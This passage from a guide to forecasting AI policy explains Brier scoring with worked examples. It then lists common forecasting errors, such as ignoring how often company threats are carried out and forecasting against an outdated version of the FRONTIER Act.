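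(4 × 0.13² + 0.87²) / 5 = 0.165.

A more confident forecaster who said 99 per cent scores 0.196, and one who said 80 per cent scores 0.160. The difference in score between forecasts of 80 and 87 per cent is far too small to show which forecaster is better after five questions, especially when all five concern the same law and companies that watch one another.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. If Congress passes no licensing law, the 7 per cent forecast scores 0.005 and a 1 per cent forecast scores 0.0001, so both look excellent. Telling them apart would take dozens of similar questions, so a forecaster should add ones that resolve within months, such as whether a company meets a filing deadline or a committee holds a vote.

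Forecasters should always report their score alongside that of a simple baseline. If the base rate alone would have scored 0.150 over 40 questions and the forecaster scored 0.170, the forecaster's adjustments made the forecasts worse.

### Where these forecasts usually go wrong

A forecast based on a company's threat should account for how often such threats are carried out. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that a company will withhold a product, because its chief executive said it would, has left out that rate. The range given earlier for threats of this kind was 30 to 60 per cent.

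Mistaking paper compliance for safety is hard to spot because outsiders can see only the documents. One test is to ask whether the forecast would change if all the documents were worthless. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Two competent experts could disagree about whether any model meets that standard, so a forecaster will be tempted to count published frameworks instead and treat the count as a measure of safety.

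A forecaster can test whether an estimate depends on one famous case by replacing that case with another. About half of Instagram's users in mainland China kept posting after the block, but probably fewer than 1 per cent of Fable 5's users could reach it during the suspension. If the estimate for a new ban moves from one figure to the other when the analogy changes, the forecaster hasn't yet asked how the ban would work.

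The last common error is to forecast compliance with an outdated version of a law. One sign of it is a question that names a bill but not the version. As written in July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state safety rules, but by November the bill would have left them in place. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance in California would have needed a different forecast for each version.
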